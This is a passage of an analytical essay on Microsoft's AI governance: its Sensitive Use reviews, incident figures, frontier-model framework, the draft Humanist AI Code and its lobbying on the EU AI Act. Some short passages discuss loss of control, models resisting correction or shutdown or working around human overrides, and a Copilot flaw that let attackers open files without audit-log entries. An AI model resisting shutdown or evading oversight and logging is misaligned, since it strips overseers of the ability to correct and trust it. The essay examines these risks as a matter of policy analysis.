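Reviewers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator from 2025, noticed that it might draw children without being explicitly asked to, for example in response to a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

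Two Sensitive Use reviews give more direct evidence about the Office's influence. For Cowork, the Sensitive Uses team and the Red Team identified the main risks, and the product team responded with safeguards, including the approval step. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records, the Office helped identify the dangers of answers without a credible source and answers that missed important context.

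Microsoft designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions because users may leave out relevant details. In its example, a user with calf pain does not mention a recent long-haul flight. The product was also designed to favour credible medical sources, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026, Microsoft released it only to selected adults in the United States, because its user research before release had covered that group.

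All of these products came out, however. The 2026 report's section on release decisions doesn't give the number of products that reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for more work. Microsoft does say that teams halt deployment of Ask Microsoft, a customer service agent on its websites, when the agent falls short of the quality bar in tests, but it gives no example of this happening. Some teams may abandon a bad idea after early advice, and a count of formal refusals would miss those cases. Still, Microsoft could publish such a count without identifying any product, and readers would learn more about the reviewers' power from it than from another rise in the number of reviews.

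Incidents after release are another check on the review process. Microsoft reported that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved malicious users and none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. That is a good result if the threshold for an incident is low, but a chatbot can give many bad answers without triggering a formal incident response.

In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions and opened full AI safety or security cases for more than 600. It classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm from AI, which would be about 80 cases.

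Outside researchers also discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the expected entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The response looks thorough, but outsiders found the flaw when the product was already on the market.

### Frontier models and the Humanist AI Code

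The most advanced models also come under the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, which grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI organisations made in May 2024. Under the framework, Microsoft watches for dangerous capabilities, then assesses and reduces the risk. The rewritten Standard includes matching requirements for frontier models.

Microsoft revised the framework in early 2026, and its 2026 report describes the revision in two ways that seem to conflict. In one passage, Microsoft says it updated the framework to address loss of control, the risk that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. In another, it says the changes clarify how it tracks this risk and "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Both can be true if Microsoft was already tracking loss of control but had not described this clearly. In that case, the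 revision is better evidence of openness than of stricter rules.

Loss of control is also the main concern of the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft AI, the company's in-house model developer, released on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. A model would also have to treat any breach of the Code as a failure, even if it completed its task.

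The Standard sets out what employees must assess, test and document, while the Code describes how a model should behave. Both cover human oversight. A5 of the Standard calls for people who can override a system, but an override is of little use if the model works around it.

The Code is also much narrower in scope. Gibson (2026) reported in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that it sets boundaries for Microsoft's own MAI models. The Standard also covers products that Microsoft builds on other companies' models, including OpenAI's. An agent that Microsoft builds on an OpenAI model would therefore have to meet the Standard but not the Code.

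Microsoft could connect the two by turning the Code's rules into release criteria. For example, a team could set a limit on how often a model resists shutdown in tests, and reviewers could hold back a model that exceeded it. Without such criteria, the Code would state what Microsoft wants from a model but not what happens when the model falls short. There is still time to add them, since Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft is to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

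## The EU AI Act and what Microsoft asked lawmakers to change

Microsoft can rewrite its own Standard, as it did in 2026, but it cannot rewrite the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act sorts AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result. High-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, are legal but come with duties such as risk management, testing and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. Most other AI has few obligations or none. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, broadly the organisation that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

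Microsoft is usually the provider, so it had an obvious interest in where lawmakers drew the line between the two.

### From the white paper to the first draft

The European Commission set out its first ideas in a white paper in February 2020. Information Age reported that Crampton welcomed them at Microsoft's innovation centre in Brussels. She wanted the scope of the rules to depend on how severe the potential harm could be, with a focus on higher-risk applications. She also wanted lawmakers to proceed in steps, because some of the questions were hard. Microsoft formally replied to the white paper in June, and its *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (2020) also praised the Commission for its proposal.

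Crampton also argued in Brussels that suppliers can design accountability into a product. Her example was a camera system that does not capture an image unless the lighting is good enough. A supplier can add such a limit without knowing who the customer is or what the pictures are for.

The Commission published its draft law in April 2021, and Microsoft commented about six months later. *A Balancing Act*, published under Microsoft's byline rather than Crampton's, backed the draft's "vision and direction" but called many of its requirements too prescriptive. Microsoft wanted requirements based on outcomes and processes. It also wanted the law to recognise deployers as a separate group with their own responsibilities, and to place post-release monitoring as close as possible to a system's use.

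The Standard already works this way. Its main weakness is that the company decides what counts as good enough, and a law designed the same way would have the same weakness.

### The restaurant example

To show why the deployer matters, Microsoft described a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. The restaurant first uses it to find positive feedback in many customer reviews, where misreading a sarcastic review does little harm. It then uses the same service to scan CVs for key words and draw up a shortlist, where a mistake could keep an applicant from getting a job.

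Microsoft concluded that accountability should rest with those closest to the people affected, particularly for high-risk services. It said suppliers often can't see how customers use their services, but should still test and explain their systems and have governance procedures.

The example is a good argument for regulating uses, because the restaurant knows that it is hiring and can have a person read the rejected CVs. The example is less convincing about monitoring. If the restaurant receives 40 CVs in a year and shortlists ten, it has far too few cases to tell whether the service favours one group of applicants. Microsoft could test the service on thousands of CVs, so it may notice a pattern before the restaurant does, and only Microsoft could retrain the model.

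### The dispute over general-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 draft did not cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. France proposed adding such models in 2022, while it chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Its proposed rules were lighter than those for high-risk systems and would have let providers check their own compliance.

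That autumn, Microsoft objected in an open letter to the Czech government, which had taken over the chair. In the letter, quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), Microsoft saw "no need" for a specific section on such AI. Microsoft argued that a supplier can't meet the high-risk requirements without knowing the tool's purpose. Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, using interviews and documents from freedom of information requests.

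The group answered that Microsoft's approach would free the large developers from responsibility and leave their customers to comply. Most small companies will never build a model from scratch, so they would be responsible for technology they did not make. Schyns cites the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms. Its secretary general said large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign a letter against the general-purpose proposals. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. BSA, the trade association behind the letter, argued instead that the rules would burden small developers too and could deprive users of useful tools.

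Microsoft was right that some requirements make little sense until a model has a specific use. Whether a language model is accurate enough, for example, depends on whether it will sort reviews or job applicants. This is a reason to exempt general-purpose models from the full high-risk regime, but not from all rules. A developer can document its training data, secure the model and test it for dangerous abilities before it has any customers. Microsoft's own testers checked OpenAI's model for such abilities in 2022, before the new Bing launched.

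How much a supplier knows about its customers' uses also depends partly on how it sells. A few months before the letter, Microsoft had started requiring face recognition customers to apply for access and choose from approved uses. Doing this for every customer of a cheap text service would be expensive, but the face recognition example shows that suppliers have some choice in how much they know.

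Corporate Europe Observatory's argument is also incomplete. Microsoft had accepted in 2021 that suppliers have duties too, so it did not hold that customers should do everything. And a small firm would face the high-risk rules only if it used the model for something like hiring. Still, the letter asked lawmakers to leave developers' duties out of a dedicated section, and a customer can't easily write a contract that makes Microsoft accept those duties.

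### How Microsoft's requests changed in 2023

The Council postponed the detailed rules in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft kept lobbying, and at a meeting with the Commission in March 2023 it asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. By the autumn it accepted some rules for these models. In a position paper of 13 October, it asked lawmakers to cover only the most capable "foundation models", the term then used for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

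News that negotiators were considering a tiered approach became public on 17 October. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that Microsoft influenced them. The group also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. This shows who got access but not whose arguments prevailed. France and Germany had their own reasons to want lighter rules, since each had a start-up building large models.

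Several of Microsoft's other requests are easier to compare with the law that resulted.

| Microsoft's request | What the final Act does |
| --- | --- |
| A separate deployer role (2021) | Includes one |
| No section on general-purpose AI (2022) | Has a whole chapter on it |
| Duties only for the most capable foundation models (2023) | Gives all providers some duties and adds more for the most capable models |
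| No references to independent experts for foundation models (2023) | Lets providers evaluate their own models, though the Commission can appoint outside experts |
| No copyright disclosure for foundation models (2023) | Makes providers publish a summary of their training content |
| Transparency duties only for images, audio and video (2023) | Also covers text chatbots, unless it is obvious that they are AI |
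| Companies judge whether their own systems are high-risk and show the assessment on request (2023) | Allows this within limits, but makes them register the system |

Microsoft lost the argument it made in 2022 but got part of what it wanted in 2023. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes the final deal as severely watered down, with important safeguards left to a voluntary code. That description is fair when the Act is compared with Parliament's proposal, though the Act is strict compared with what Microsoft requested in its letter.

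The request on transparency is the hardest to reconcile with the Standard. Goal T3 already required Microsoft to tell people when they were dealing with an AI that could pass for human. If Corporate Europe Observatory describes the paper correctly, Microsoft wanted a weaker legal requirement than the one it had already set for itself.

The Act also covers the restaurant's case, because filtering job applications is a high-risk use. If Microsoft sells the service for hiring, Microsoft is the provider and has the heavier duties. If Microsoft sells it for other purposes and the restaurant decides to screen CVs with it, the restaurant becomes the provider. Microsoft must then supply information and technical help, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If Microsoft's documentation rules them out, the restaurant can be left without help to meet duties it is badly equipped for.

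### Crampton's account of compliance

In January 2025, shortly before the AI Act's first duties took effect, Crampton published *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, a post on how Microsoft was preparing. The post says that the company drafted the Standard "with an early version of the EU AI Act in mind". Kakar (2025) introduced it to Microsoft's partners in a piece with the same title, which named Crampton as the post's author.

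This makes the Standard look a little less like a voluntary initiative and more like preparation for a coming law. Andrew McStay suspected that the draft Act had influenced the timing of Microsoft's retreat from emotion recognition. Microsoft may have had the draft in mind, but it had little legal reason to withdraw the tool, since the 2021 proposal generally required only disclosure for emotion recognition.

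The final Act goes further and, since February 2025, has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble justifies the ban on much the same grounds as Crampton gave in 2022. But the ban depends on the setting, whereas Microsoft withdrew a product feature from nearly all customers. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in its agents' voices, but the ban does not stop it from analysing callers. The ban matters most to Microsoft for products other than Azure Face. A tool that scored meetings by reading employees' emotions from their faces, similar to the idea in the patent McStay cited, would now probably be illegal in the EU.

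In her post, Crampton explains how Microsoft handled the banned practices in general, but she doesn't discuss emotion recognition. The company sent its engineering teams a set of questions about whether their systems could involve a banned practice. Experts reviewed the answers and followed up where something was unclear. The questions then became a permanent part of the workflow for new systems. Microsoft also created new Restricted Uses, prepared guidance for its sales staff and changed its contracts, for example by forbidding customers to use its generative AI for social scoring.

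These are sensible steps, and the permanent questions are probably the most useful, because a one-off survey would soon be out of date. But a survey relies on teams recognising and reporting their own problems. Crampton did not say how many systems the review flagged or changed.

In the post, Crampton also addressed the division of duties that Microsoft had contested. She wrote that a supplier such as Microsoft must support customers who build its tools into high-risk systems, and that the company embraces this "shared responsibility". She pointed to the 33 Transparency Notes Microsoft had published since 2019 and the testing tools it offers customers. Her position is compatible with the company's 2021 position but differs from its 2022 letter.

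She did not settle when a customer that fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further for its own purposes, becomes the provider of a new one. That July, the Commission said that, as a rule of thumb, this happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few customers will come close to that threshold, so the original model's developer keeps most of the duties that Corporate Europe Observatory had feared would move to small firms.

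### The Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary Code of Practice to show how providers could meet them. Companies, civil society groups and academics gave comments, and Crampton mentions in her post that Microsoft took part.

Microsoft and Google both sent governments papers arguing that developers should be allowed, but not required, to consider large-scale, illegal discrimination as a risk. The papers used identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigated the process with the German group LobbyControl. The two companies also objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The next draft made the discrimination risk optional and softened the copyright measures, so that developers only had to make "reasonable efforts" on several points.

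The matching text is good evidence that the companies coordinated, directly or through a trade association. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because others were also pressing the Commission. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to push back against the Code.

Microsoft's experience with speech recognition suggests that discrimination can be a problem in the underlying system, not just in particular uses. The system already had a higher error rate for Black speakers when customers bought it, and a restaurant or bank could not have trained that away. The argument for treating discrimination as a problem of particular uses is that hiring and lending have their own high-risk rules.

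Microsoft signed the final Code in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused. The Code requires every developer of a top-tier model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework already covered much of this list. Discrimination is not on it, so signing required less of Microsoft than it would have under the earlier draft.

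### The Digital Omnibus and the duties in force

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay and loosen parts of the Act and other digital laws. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that the proposal was largely the result of lobbying by technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Microsoft to reply. According to the Centre, Microsoft did not respond.

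Microsoft's side of the story is missing, but its silence doesn't prove the charge true or false. One part of the Commission's proposal resembles an earlier Microsoft request. In 2023 Microsoft opposed making companies notify the authorities when they judge that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk. The Commission proposed dropping the registration of such systems. The industry as a whole also increased its spending on EU lobbying from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*.

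An August 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* lists the Omnibus among the texts the company takes into account as it adds disclosures to its generative AI.

In December 2026 the Act's duties stand roughly as follows:

- **Banned practices:** in force since February 2025, including the ban on inferring emotions at work.
- **General-purpose models:** in force since August 2025 for new models. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.
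- **Transparency:** due since August 2026 for chatbots and deepfakes. The Omnibus gives generative systems that were already on the market extra time to add machine-readable marks to their output.
- **High-risk uses:** originally due in August 2026 for areas such as hiring and credit. The Omnibus moves this to as late as December 2027, so these duties do not appear to apply yet.

The delay affects both the loan applicant and the job applicant whom Crampton and Microsoft used as examples to explain their approach. Data protection and discrimination law still protect both. But Microsoft's internal rules remain the main safeguard for the design and testing of the software, more than four years after the company published the Standard to fill a gap in the law.

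### AI sovereignty

By 2026 European customers were also worried about depending on American suppliers. In a post titled *One year on*, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) acknowledged that organisations across Europe wanted to keep control of their data and critical operations. Crampton told Euronews that July that "AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone".

*Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (Allen, 2026) quotes the same line from an interview Crampton gave at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Allen reports that she defined sovereignty as control rather than isolation. In her view, countries should use the best technology from anywhere, adapt it to their own laws, languages and values, and decide how to deploy and govern it. She also warned that the digital divide between rich and poor countries could grow into a larger AI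 divide.

Allen, an analyst who covers the cloud industry, called this a clever position for Microsoft because it lets the company assure governments that they can buy from it without giving up sovereignty. The position is also realistic for many countries, as few can afford to train a leading model. But a government might want more than control over deployment. A ministry that runs its services on Microsoft's platform can decide who uses the AI and for what, yet it still depends on Microsoft to keep supplying the model and on the US government to allow this.
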